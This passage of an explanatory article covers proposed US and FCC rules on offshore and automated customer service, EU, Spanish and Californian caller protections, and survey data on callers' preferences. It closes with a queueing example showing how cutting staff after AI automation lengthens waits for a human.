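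Senator Gallego's office says in *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill* that the Communications Workers of America, a union with many members in call centres, strongly supports the bill. Industry analysts say it could cause more problems than it solves, and *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) collects their objections. *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a page on PolicySoup's unofficial tracker, lists the Senate bill as still in committee. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again.

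A second proposal, *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms. It covers phone, cable and satellite companies and their internet services. It would limit the share of customer calls they handle abroad, possibly to 30%, require good English from foreign staff, and let callers ask for someone in the United States. The FCC took comments until June 2026, and in November The Straits Times still described the rules as proposals.

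Sharath Narayana, whose company Sanas sells accent software to offshore call centres, says in Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative* that the FCC's onshoring plan risks increasing automation. He has an interest in keeping calls offshore, but he has a point, because where wages are higher, an AI agent can pay for itself by resolving a smaller share of calls. A rule meant to bring jobs back to the United States could therefore lead to companies like Yellow.ai automating some of them.

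Elsewhere, some protections for callers are already law. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act is due to require companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that gives customers of large companies the right to speak to a person. California bans companies from using bots to sell something while hiding that they are bots, but the ban covers few ordinary service calls.

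### What callers want

Most callers say they would rather speak to a person. CBS News reported when the Senate bill appeared that about 70% of Americans find automated phone systems more frustrating than human staff. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer that companies not use AI in customer service, and their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person.

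We can't learn much from either survey about the best AI agents of 2026. People who complain about automated phone systems are often thinking of keypad menus that cut them off. A caller at nine in the evening may well prefer an AI agent that answers at once to waiting until morning for a person. Still, Alibaba customers gave the AI agent lower ratings than staff even when it solved their problems about as often, so bad software isn't the only reason for the dislike.

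The worry about reaching a person is well founded. Suppose the imaginary call centre gets 100 calls an hour and has 16 people on duty. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, gives an average wait of about 40 seconds. Now suppose AI agents resolve 52 of the calls and the owner cuts the team to ten, roughly in line with the remaining work. Each worker is as busy as before, but callers who need a person wait about 1 minute 45 seconds on average, because the remaining calls are longer and it takes longer for somebody in a smaller team to become free.

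An eleventh worker would bring the wait back to about 40 seconds, but the owner would be cutting the team by 31% instead of 38%. The owner would have to decide whether a shorter wait for these callers, many of them upset or in a dispute, is worth the extra wage.
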